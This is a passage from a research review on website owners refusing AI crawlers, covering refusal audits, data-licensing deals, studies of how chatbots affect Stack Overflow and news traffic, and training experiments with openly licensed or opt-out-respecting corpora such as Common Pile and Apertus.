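Chen and colleagues also trace most refusals by servers to a handful of intermediaries, such as the networks that deliver pages on a site's behalf. For the AI tools that fetch a page when a user asks about it, 88% of the refusals had no matching rule in robots.txt, so an audit of those files would miss them. Some of these refusals, however, are aimed at impostors. A genuine AI fetcher, sent from its company's published address, received 77% of the pages that the researchers' imitation had been refused. The 18–28% in the table therefore probably overstates how much real fetchers are refused. Training crawlers may fare worse, since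 a site gains nothing obvious by admitting them.

These audits can't be combined into a trend. The similar figures for large sites that fully refused a crawler in 2024 (26.5%) and top sites that refused GPTBot in 2025 (25.2%) don't establish a plateau, because one list ranks sites by tokens and the other by visits. Using a single method, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that refusals of AI crawlers rose from 2023 to 2025 while refusals of Google's search crawler stayed flat. Much of the rise came early. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) reconstructs when 93 heavily cited sites that now refuse GPTBot added the rule, and reports that 38–47% had done so within 30 days of its becoming available and 58–60% within 120 days.

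### Which news stays open

News outlets rated politically neutral or highly accurate are more likely to refuse AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked up 3,668 outlets in Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for political leaning and accuracy. They found that 58.0% of neutral outlets refused GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets rated high for accuracy, 55.4% refused it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) similarly found that 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

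Ratings by one organisation are open to dispute, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted 15,200 sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Of the sites with a mixed audience, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side. The left–right difference disappears on this measure, but the gap between mixed-audience and partisan sites remains. In September 2022, before the AI rules existed, both groups refused Common Crawl at about the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%.

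It is less clear whether this has changed the training data. In FineWeb, a popular corpus filtered from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, a relative increase of 12%. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases, 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, over a somewhat different period. These are hard to reconcile with the 12% figure, which is safer to use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused the shift, which could also come from partisan sites publishing more. They suggest that developers adjust their sampling to restore the balance. A steward could do this too, if enough moderate outlets stay open.

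### Who gets paid

Some of the text that is closed to crawlers is for sale. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025 and reports that only 7 pay the people who made the material. The publisher HarperCollins, for example, splits $5,000 per book equally with the author, and the French newspaper *Le Monde* passes a quarter of its AI revenue to its journalists. Reddit receives about $60 million a year from Google for its users' posts, and the users get none of it.

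The "7 of 24" figure supports the claim that most creators are left out, but it is less reliable as a rate. One of the seven is a legal settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars over books it had used without permission. The 24 also include a free public dataset, Salesforce's purchase of a software company and Meta's purchase of a stake in a data-labelling firm. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that the remaining 17 reward only intermediaries, but their table marks several of these as unclear, partial or not applicable.

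*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger list that shows a similar pattern. Of its 73 publicly known deals, 24 have OpenAI as the buyer, and only six mention sharing revenue with creators. This list is also loose, since four of its entries are lawsuits. The two lists disagree about some individual deals. The longer one does not record *Le Monde*'s payments to journalists as revenue sharing, and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith's deal with OpenAI appears as at least $16 million a year in one list and as undisclosed in the other.

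The disclosed payments in the longer list total $677.3 million, less than half of the Anthropic settlement. But 57 of the 73 entries have no public price, so nobody outside the companies knows the size of the market.

### How exclusive the deals are

The public record gives little support to the claim, made by campaigners such as Macpherson and Tumadóttir, that AI companies are locking up data through exclusive deals. In Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table, the only content licence marked exclusive is News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth over 250 million dollars across five years. That entry cites News Corp's announcement and *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, rather than the contract. The other two entries marked exclusive are the corporate purchases.

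Many owners have sold the same material to more than one company. Jia and colleagues list the picture agency Shutterstock as selling to Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Reddit, Stack Overflow and the Associated Press each have deals with both Google and OpenAI. The contracts for these sources therefore can't be exclusive, but the price may still shut out all but the largest companies.

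Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times* of London, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others by name. These arrangements look exclusive, and a developer without a contract is shut out of all six. But robots.txt is an unreliable guide to who holds a licence, because a buyer can receive articles through a private feed. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, *Le Monde* has also sold its content to Perplexity, an AI search company. More publishers are moving towards approved lists. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved.

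The terms of most deals are secret. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark Universal's and Warner's music licences as non-exclusive but also list their terms as undisclosed, so "non-exclusive" may mean only that nobody has reported an exclusivity clause. The foreclosure argument depends on irreplaceable sources being under exclusive contract. So far, one possible case has been reported, and outsiders cannot check a large number of other contracts.

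### Archives and researchers

Website owners who want to stop AI companies often refuse non-profits' crawlers too. Common Crawl is the most affected, because anyone can download what it collects, so OpenAI could still get the pages of a site that refuses only OpenAI's crawler. In IPTC's count, 41.3% of publishers refuse Common Crawl, more than refuse any AI company. 16.7% refuse the crawler of the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind Olmo 3, and about 11% refuse the Internet Archive's two crawlers.

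Most owners seem to see a difference between archiving and training. In 2024, among sites that refused at least one organisation on Longpre and colleagues' list, 83% refused Common Crawl and 32% refused the Internet Archive. But some owners ban all crawlers because that is easier than keeping up with a growing list of names, and this also bars historians and academics. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them on subjects other than AI. Sites block an unfamiliar bot with a research-sounding name less often than an AI company's bot, but Chen and colleagues found that 5.7% of popular sites still blocked one, compared with 0.5% that blocked a Firefox browser.

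Publishers' blocks on crawlers are a problem for anyone planning a shared corpus. A company that is refused access can buy a licence, but a publisher trying to sell licences will want to keep out a public archive that gives copies to everyone. The corpus's steward would probably need its own separately named crawler, and some limit on who may use the results, before many publishers would let it in.

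### Obedience, harm and value

Audits of robots.txt count requests not to crawl, not whether crawlers comply. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that training data has got worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a decline in quality in FineWeb, using an automatic score for educational quality. The share of text that met the threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Yet over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for the corpus's educational subset came from pages that now refuse Common Crawl. On this one measure, in English, other pages have made up for that loss.

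Token counts are also a poor guide to what the missing text is worth. Longpre and colleagues compared C4's largest sites with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens, but fewer than 1% of the requests were about news. Over 30% asked for creative writing, which those sites hardly contain. Losing the news sites could still matter to users, because a model may draw on old news reports to answer a question about history, medicine or a small town's mayor. Longpre and colleagues concede that this would be extremely hard to measure.

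## Natural experiments on contributors and publishers

Finding out whether chatbots make people write less, or whether a site gains anything by refusing AI crawlers, requires an estimate of what would have happened without the chatbots or the refusal. Counting refusals doesn't provide that estimate. Economists often get one from a natural experiment, an event that affects some people or websites and not others for reasons unrelated to how they were already doing.

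The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a forum falls from 100 posts a day to 60 after a chatbot comes out, while a similar forum whose members can't use the chatbot falls from 50 to 40. The second forum lost 20%, so the first would probably have fallen to 80 without the chatbot. It fell to 60, so the estimated effect is a 25% reduction from 80. The method assumes that both forums would have changed by the same percentage without the chatbot. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the two forums moved together before the chatbot came out. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that affected only one forum at the same time.

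### Programmers who stopped asking

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free, is an important source of training data. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site's parent network supplied 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to the Pile, a widely used training corpus.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measures the effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after the release. Relative to the other sites,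 posting fell by an average of 15% over that period and by about 25% by the end of it.

The comparison is needed because Stack Overflow had been shrinking for years, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard the 25% estimate as a lower bound, since some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions and ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. It is a lower bound only if nothing else caused posting trends on the sites to diverge. For example, the invasion of Ukraine visibly disrupted posting in early 2022, and if the Russian site was still recovering a year later, the comparison would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect. Using four sites makes it less likely that disruption in one country explains the whole result.

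Posting fell by similar amounts among newcomers and among people with more than 100 earlier posts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the loss wasn't limited to beginners' questions or duplicates. Posting fell most for widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, on which ChatGPT had the most training data.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline at Stack Overflow, using different comparisons. They predicted the site's traffic from a weighted mix of other popular websites and estimated that ChatGPT reduced this traffic by about a million visitors a day, or 12%. The number of questions on its 50 most popular topics also fell compared with the same months a year earlier.

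Burtch and colleagues concluded that newer users were the most likely to leave, which seems to contradict del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' finding of similar falls at every level of experience. However, the two teams measured experience differently. Burtch and colleagues used how long each person asking a question had held an account, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted earlier posts and included answers. Someone who joined ten years ago and posted twice is established on the first measure and inexperienced on the second.

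People who stopped posting may have kept asking questions in private conversations with a chatbot. Those conversations belong to the company that runs it, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, so the company can learn from them while its competitors and the public cannot. Some of the knowledge may therefore still exist but no longer reach a shared corpus, which is a different loss from the underproduction in the economic models, where people stop finding things out.

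### Why Reddit's programmers kept posting

Burtch and colleagues repeated their analysis on Reddit communities that discuss the same programming topics and found no detectable decline. Their explanation is that people use Stack Overflow mainly to exchange information, while Reddit's programmers also come for each other's company, which a chatbot replaces less well.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, found the same contrast by comparing people instead of websites. They tracked the desktop browsing of 2,041 households that started using chatbots at different times, mostly during 2023, and compared those that had started with those that hadn't yet. After starting, people visited Stack Overflow less, but their visits to Reddit and Wikipedia did not change significantly. Their use of search engines fell by more than 20% after about 20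 weeks, and small websites lost visits while the most popular ones did not.

This is useful support, but the Stack Overflow result comes from only 287 people and measures reading more than writing. People also choose when to start using a chatbot, and a job change might lead someone both to start using one and to stop visiting Stack Overflow.

A bigger problem is that Reddit differs from Stack Overflow in more than its social ties. A request for opinions or career advice has no single right answer, so early ChatGPT may have been a poor substitute for Reddit even for people who felt no attachment to it. The Reddit data also end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so communities that held up against the first version may still lose activity to current ones.

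There is better evidence that other people's responses keep contributors going. In an experiment covering 22,856 Stack Overflow users, Wachs and colleagues randomly gave some new questions one or two anonymous upvotes (the site's mark of approval) and left others alone. Within four weeks, 28.8% of users who got an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest, and 18.4% had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote made no further difference. The effect on asking faded by twelve weeks, but the effect on answering lasted.

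Part of the effect on answering seems to come from users getting help themselves. An upvote moves a question up the rankings, which makes an answer more likely, and people who get an answer seem more willing to help others. The main weakness is that some users dropped out of the data when their questions were deleted, which happened more often in the group without upvotes. Wachs and colleagues found that their results held under worst-case assumptions about the missing users.

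The effect is small compared with the decline. Upvoting 1,000 people's questions would lead about 21 more people to answer questions within a month, while Stack Overflow lost a quarter of its posts. The experiment also finished just before ChatGPT came out. Stronger recognition may have a larger effect. Wachs and colleagues cite earlier experiments on Wikipedia in which symbolic awards raised editor retention by roughly 20% and tokens of appreciation from fellow editors raised productivity by 60%. They also cite evidence that paying people tends to weaken their other motives for contributing. A steward with money to spend on increasing contributions might therefore do better to fund moderators and tools that help newcomers get answers than to pay for each post, though nobody has compared the two in a community that is losing members to chatbots.

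### Photographers and encyclopedia editors

Contributors can also leave a site because of how others use their work. Christian Peukert and colleagues studied how photographers on Unsplash, a site for sharing pictures for free, responded after some of their pictures went into an AI training dataset. According to Wachs and colleagues' summary of the 2024 study, the affected photographers uploaded less and left the site at higher rates.

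This comparison works only if the affected photographers would otherwise have behaved like everyone else. If the dataset favoured popular photographers, for example, they might have had other places to go. What would persuade photographers to stay depends on why they left. Those who objected to not being asked might stay if they had a vote on such uses, while those who expected to lose customers to AI-generated pictures would probably want money or a way to opt out.

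The evidence on Wikipedia is more mixed. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, as described by Padilla and colleagues, compared popular new articles that were similar to ChatGPT's output with those that were less similar. The more similar articles lost more readers and more editing. But this is a relative decline, which could happen without any fall in total editing if editors moved to subjects that ChatGPT covered badly.

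Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reduced daily visits to the Wikipedia articles they affected. Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in Wikipedia visits, but this doesn't contradict the first result, because their data predate the summaries and cover Wikipedia as a whole. The summaries also appear when a reader would otherwise have clicked on the article. If new editors mostly start out as readers, fewer visits should eventually mean fewer editors, but none of these three studies measures that link.

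### What blocking costs a publisher

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, found that large news publishers lost traffic after blocking AI crawlers. They compared publishers that had blocked a crawler with those that hadn't yet done so or never did. In the first version of the paper, total visits fell by 23%, and visits by a panel of real households fell by 14%. The estimates in the April 2026 revision are much smaller.

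| Source of traffic data | First version | April 2026 version, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb (estimated total visits) | −23.1% | −7.1% (−13.2% to −0.7%) |
| Comscore (household panel) | −13.9% | −6.3% (−13.9% to +2.1%) |
| Semrush (estimated visits) | Not used | −6.7% (−13.5% to +0.7%) |

The first version measured monthly visits. The revision measures weekly visits, from 12 weeks before a block to 6 weeks after it, and stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the lower figure to the different time windows and updated methods. A six-week window leaves less time for unrelated events to affect the result, but it misses any effect that builds slowly. When Zhao and Berman extended the window, the estimates stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The revision is evidence of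 a modest short-term loss, and the 23% figure is out of date.

Even the short-term loss is uncertain. Two of the three intervals include zero, and all three come from 30 publishers, 24 of which blocked a crawler at some point. The loss also appears mainly at large sites. Among publishers ranked 101 to 500 by traffic, the estimate was a gain of about 2%, but its interval runs from a 9% loss to a 14% gain, so small publishers may not differ from large ones.

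Zhao and Berman's main explanation for the loss is that chatbots mention a publisher less often after it blocks them, so fewer people think of visiting its site. In support, they note that before May 2024 the decline in news traffic was mostly in direct visits rather than visits from search engines.

The timing makes this explanation doubtful. Nearly all chatbots available up to the end of 2023 answered from fixed training data, as Padilla and colleagues point out. A publisher that changed its robots.txt file that autumn could not remove its articles from a model already trained on them. Even now, blocking doesn't reliably prevent mentions. According to PPC Land, the marketing company BuzzStream found that AI tools still cited 70.6% of the top news sites that blocked the crawler ChatGPT uses to fetch pages for its users.

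Losing clicks from chatbots can't explain a 7% fall either. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites data from Chartbeat, which measures publishers' traffic, showing that chatbots still supplied less than 1% of the page views that came through links from elsewhere. The share would have been even smaller in 2023.

Another possible explanation for the fall is that publishers made other changes when they started blocking. Zhao and Berman checked the robots.txt files and found that 19 of the 24 publishers had changed nothing else in them. But a publisher could have tightened its paywall in the same month without changing that file. Zhao and Berman also assigned publishers made-up blocking dates and, in two of the three versions of this test, never found a fall as large as the real one. This makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule out that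 publishers changed their paywalls at the same time.

### When Google answers first

AI summaries in search results are a larger threat to traffic, and the evidence is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen recruited over 1,000 people in early 2026 to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid Google's AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. When a summary appeared, people made 39.8% fewer clicks on ordinary links to outside sites, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%.

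Google has argued that the remaining visits are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they reached or how quickly they left. People who saw the summaries didn't rate their searches as better or find information more easily. Clicks on adverts did not change, so the outside websites bore the loss of traffic.

The 39.8% applies only to searches that trigger a summary. If a quarter of a site's search visits came from such searches, the site would lose about 10% of its search visits. The participants had also agreed to install a research tool, and two weeks is too short to show whether people change their habits. Chartbeat's figures suggest the wider decline is real but uneven. Page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, while publishers' total weekly page views fell only 6% from 2024 to 2025. Axios describes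 a fall of that size as normal, partly because 2025 had fewer elections to report on.

Blocking does little to prevent this loss of clicks, because a summary built from other sources will still appear above the link to a publisher that has opted out. Being cited doesn't help much either, since links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. Agarwal and Sen therefore doubt that letting publishers opt out, as the UK's competition regulator has proposed, would solve the problem on its own.

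Lost traffic matters for a training corpus mainly if it leads publishers to produce less, and there is no clear sign of this so far. Zhao and Berman found that advertisements for editorial jobs held up better than those for other jobs at the same publishers. The number of article sections on publishers' web pages fell by 31% relative to retailers' pages, but that result is not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The section count is also a crude measure of output, since a redesigned page can have fewer sections and the same amount of news.

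### What refusals do to the remaining sources

One publisher's decision to block also affects which sources everyone else gets. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) followed 8,082 news and media sites from 2022 to 2025. They counted a site as closed to an AI service if it blocked the service's crawlers that find or fetch pages to answer users' questions. For most services, this leaves out crawlers that only collect training data, so the results are about AI search and apply to a training corpus only by analogy.

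As in the earlier audits, accurate outlets did most of the blocking. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high or very high for accuracy made up 54.5% of the sample but 85–97% of those that blocked, depending on the AI service. To see how blocking changed the available sources, Zhou and colleagues averaged the accuracy ratings of the sites that remained open, weighting each site by its 2022 search traffic. Because the weights are fixed, the average changes only when sites block access, not when some become more popular.

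By this measure, the sources open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less accurate. Those open to Google's Gemini stayed about the same, and fewer sites had blocked Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok. The change was modest, within about half a point on a ten-point scale. AI services also choose among the sources they can reach, and in 2025 all five sent users to more accurate outlets, on average, than ordinary search did. So publishers' refusals seem to have made the available sources less accurate without yet making AI search less accurate than ordinary search.

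Blocking Perplexity's crawlers cut the visits it sent to a site by 46–48%. Before they blocked Perplexity, these sites had followed the same trend as sites that didn't block it, which supports the conclusion that blocking caused the drop. The exact percentage is less certain, because the method can be sensitive to how it treats months in which Perplexity sent a site few or no visitors. Chatbots supply so few of publishers' visits that losing even half of Perplexity's matters little for now.

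Some of those visits seem to go to competitors. Zhou and colleagues estimate that when an extra 10% of similarly sized sites (weighted by traffic) block Perplexity, a site gets about 52% more visits from it. The gains were smaller when the blocking sites were similar in accuracy (17%) or political leaning (4%). The 52% figure is probably too high. Perplexity grew quickly over these years, and if most of the new visits went to large sites while large sites were also blocking more, the method would show a gain even if no visits moved between sites. The test with randomly reassigned ratings doesn't rule this out, because shuffling site sizes also removes any link between size and growth.

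If competitors do pick up the visits, a single publisher has little bargaining power. It loses some readers to a rival, while the AI company loses very little, much as in the economic model where one source can replace another. Publishers covering the same subject would have more power if they refused access together and offered to restore it on shared terms. A commons could then offer its members bargaining power that blocking alone does not provide. Readers would be at risk during the dispute, however, because the accurate outlets that are already most likely to block would probably join first.

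## Training experiments with openly licensed and opt-out-respecting data

If the most accurate publishers keep refusing AI crawlers, a shared corpus may have to exclude their work. The quality of a model trained on the remaining text would depend on what the corpus is allowed to include. A strict steward would accept only openly licensed text, which anyone may copy, change and share, and public-domain text, which has no copyright. A more relaxed steward would accept any public page whose owner has not opted out.

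These rules can give different results for the same page. Answers on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, carry an open licence, but the network's robots.txt disallows AI crawlers. The strict steward would therefore include the answers, while the relaxed one would exclude them.

### The Common Pile and licence laundering

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, using only public domain and openly licensed material. The sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, old books, wikis and open-source code. The team excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions.

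The main difficulty was licence laundering, in which someone puts a false open licence on another person's work. For example, a YouTube user might upload a commercial audiobook and label it Creative Commons, a family of standard licences that includes several open ones. If developers rely on that label, their corpus will include a book that its author never openly licensed. Copyright complaints have already led to takedowns of training datasets, including the Pile.

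Software can find open licences quickly, but it can't easily tell who had the right to grant them. Kandpal and colleagues therefore chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, looking for ones that publish their own material, and transcribed 1.1 million videos. For ordinary web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons notices. Many notices covered only a photo on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where everything had an open licence. They left out smaller sites because nobody had time to check them. Licence laundering, in which people put open licences on work they don't have the rights to, thus limits how fast the corpus can grow, because people have to verify its sources.

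### What the Comma models matched

Kandpal and colleagues compared datasets by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile outscored those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test, and the one trained on the Pile on all but two. The model trained on FineWeb, which is mostly unlicensed web text, scored highest on most tests. The Common Pile model did better than the FineWeb model on school and university exam questions but clearly worse on everyday common sense. One of the common-sense tests draws on knowledge found in personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.

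The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The 1-trillion-token model beat Meta's original Llama and other models of the same size and token budget on more than half the tests. It did especially well on programming but again lagged on common sense. The 2-trillion-token model performed roughly as well as Llama 2, an early OLMo and an early DeepSeek model.

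Those comparison models are now very old, dating from 2023 and early 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, included as a more modern reference, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat Comma on most tests. The experiment is good evidence that openly licensed text can be about as useful per token as the web text of 2023, but it doesn't show that there is enough openly licensed text.

Kandpal and colleagues planned for up to six passes through some sources in the 1-trillion-token run. The longer run went through some sources up to 16 times, and they already expected diminishing returns at that point. Reaching 36 trillion tokens would require going through the whole mix 36 times and some sources more than 200 times.

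### More languages and older books

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about 2 trillion tokens of mostly public-domain text in many languages. It includes two sources that the Common Pile team had rejected over licence laundering: a large set of YouTube transcripts and OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers with some inaccurate licence information. The corpus adds a lot of text that is missing from web collections. It shares fewer than 2% of pages with FineWeb among FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains.

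Langlais and colleagues say their models perform comparably to others of the same size. This is true for grammar, where their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 79.9%, but overstated for understanding. When choosing between two endings to a short story, their model was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 59.4% for Gemma. They also acknowledge that the corpus alone is large enough to train only small models.

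Libraries are another source of text that web crawlers miss. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) released 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, containing 242 billion tokens, equal to about 4% of the tokens in Olmo 3's training mix. About 60% of the wider collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so it has little on modern medicine or computing, and some of the books contain the racism and sexism of their time. Although the books are out of copyright, Harvard attached non-commercial terms at launch, which would have excluded the release under the Common Pile's rules.

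Clearing the rights to text takes work even when the text is a century old. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from before 1918. The holding libraries stated that 93.0% of the documents from the Internet Archive were in the public domain, but these made up only 84.1% of the data by size. The project published the basis for each document's rights status, which could save later users from repeating the work.

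### The cost of honouring refusals

The relaxed rule gives developers far more text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how following it, instead of ignoring refusals, affects model performance. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Removing sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025 left a second version with 8% fewer tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

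Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without opted-out data averaged 42.8%. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers from the training data, the average was 42.6%.

These results are good evidence against a large loss, but they can't rule out a small one. On one five-option test, both models scored about 20%, the same as guessing, so that test could hardly have detected any damage. The 0.3-point advantage for honouring refusals also depends on a single test, without which the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points.

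Some of the refused text also stayed in the corpus because other sites had copied it. The share of documents containing a long passage that matched *The New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three quarters of these documents remained. The loss from honouring refusals is therefore small partly because blocking one website doesn't remove its articles from the rest of the web.

The losses were clearer for some kinds of knowledge. The model trained without sites that had opted out was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at spotting false claims designed to mislead it. Performance on medicine also fell. In a longer experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without these sites, then added some back for a final 100 billion. Adding medical sites raised accuracy on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%, and on biomedical research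 questions from 61.4% to 63.0%. Adding unrelated sites moved these scores by up to about one point, so the medical effect is small but probably real.

Adding back news or science sites produced no consistent gain. But the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about 1 billion, so medicine may have stood out because there was more medical data.

### Apertus

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the relaxed rule to much larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss team trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. In January 2025, they checked the robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site refused AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every earlier crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English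 tokens.

The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission. Requiring evidence of permission instead would shrink a commons to a tiny fraction of its size. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) extended the team's rule to a large collection of web pages with images. Excluding known refusals removed about 2% of the collection, while keeping only domains whose robots.txt files were on record would have removed about 96%.

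Apertus 1.5 builds on the first models with up to 4 trillion more training tokens. The table compares its 8B version with other models, all answering without writing out their reasoning first. Anyone can download Llama and Qwen, but their developers have not released the training data.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
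| General knowledge (MMLU) | 60.6 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 83.7 |
| General knowledge, many languages (Global-MMLU) | 55.5 | 59.4 | 46.4 | 56.9 | 74.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 68.4 | 87.1 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 19.6 | 51.2 | 77.2 | 47.6 | 87.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 41.4 | 68.8 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 88.3 |

Apertus 1.5 8B is about as good as Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024, and follows instructions better than any other model in the table. It is far behind Qwen3.5 in knowledge, mathematics and programming. The 70B version also trails the best downloadable models on most tests.

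These models differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of refusals. Both versions of Apertus followed the same rule, yet the 8B model's mathematics score rose from 19.6% to 51.2% with a better data mix and more training. The smaller but controlled experiment by Fan and colleagues is therefore still needed to measure that effect.

### What is missing

Recent news is scarce under the strict rule, because few news sites use open licences and library newspapers are old. Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* reports that Harvard's project planned to add historic newspapers from Boston, which don't cover recent events. The experiment that excluded news sites suggests that a small model performs almost as well without them. But it used old crawls in which other sites had already repeated the news, and a corpus that must stay up to date would still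 need a source of new reporting.

Openly licensed datasets also contain little conversation. The Common Pile has questions from Stack Exchange, discussions of code and two decades of chat logs from the Ubuntu software project, so most of its conversations are probably about computers. Langlais and colleagues say Common Corpus contains no data for teaching a model to follow instructions.

A lot of useful text in specialist fields lacks a suitable licence. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) checked 2,657 articles in a biomedical training set and found that only 1,431, or 54%, had permissive licences. Its standard was stricter than the Common Pile's because it also excluded licences that require adapted versions to carry the same terms.

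Smaller languages are much better represented under the relaxed rule. Apertus covers 1,811 languages, although many have little text, while Common Corpus has at least 10 billion tokens in only nine. National projects have filled some gaps by buying or negotiating access to text, which improves their own models but adds nothing to the shared corpus. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) reports that the Dutch model's developers added privately licensed text that they can't publish. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that about 99% of its training mix is publicly obtainable, a much looser standard than openly licensed, and that the rest is a commercial archive.

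A national library may be able to do more. According to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), Norway's national library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Rights holders agreed to let the researchers use this material, but that consent does not by itself allow the material to be released to the public.

### Whether synthetic text can fill the gaps

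Synthetic text, written by AI models, can supply some of what is missing, especially worked reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained versions of their 8B model on the same questions and answers, with and without step-by-step reasoning from larger models. Training on the reasoning raised scores on mathematics tests by 7 to 18 points when the model was allowed to reason before answering. It also lowered scores on two tests of following instructions by 12 to 14 points, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself in about a quarter of its attempts at reasoning.

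Synthetic text helps much less with recent news or new medical findings, because somebody has to report the event or run the trial first. Synthetic translations can bring existing knowledge into a smaller language, but they can't recover local knowledge that nobody has written down.

Synthetic text also brings back the problem of consent, since the model that writes it may have learned from sites whose owners refused. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out because it is unclear whether a developer can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Synthetic datasets can also carry false licence labels. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents a Tamil language model, describes an instruction dataset labelled with an open software licence, although the terms of the Stanford data behind it forbid commercial use. A steward who accepted synthetic text would need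 to record which model wrote it and what that model was trained on, but many developers don't disclose their training data.

### What small models cannot show

Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option questions about *New York Times* articles. Their small model scored 28.9% after training on all the data and 27.5% after training without sites that had opted out, while random guessing would score 25%. Without being given the articles, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.7%. DeepSeek-R1 was used to help write the questions, and some answers may be guessable from the wording, but the difference is still very large. Because the small model learned almost nothing from the newspaper even when trained on it, the experiment can't show how much a larger model would lose without it.

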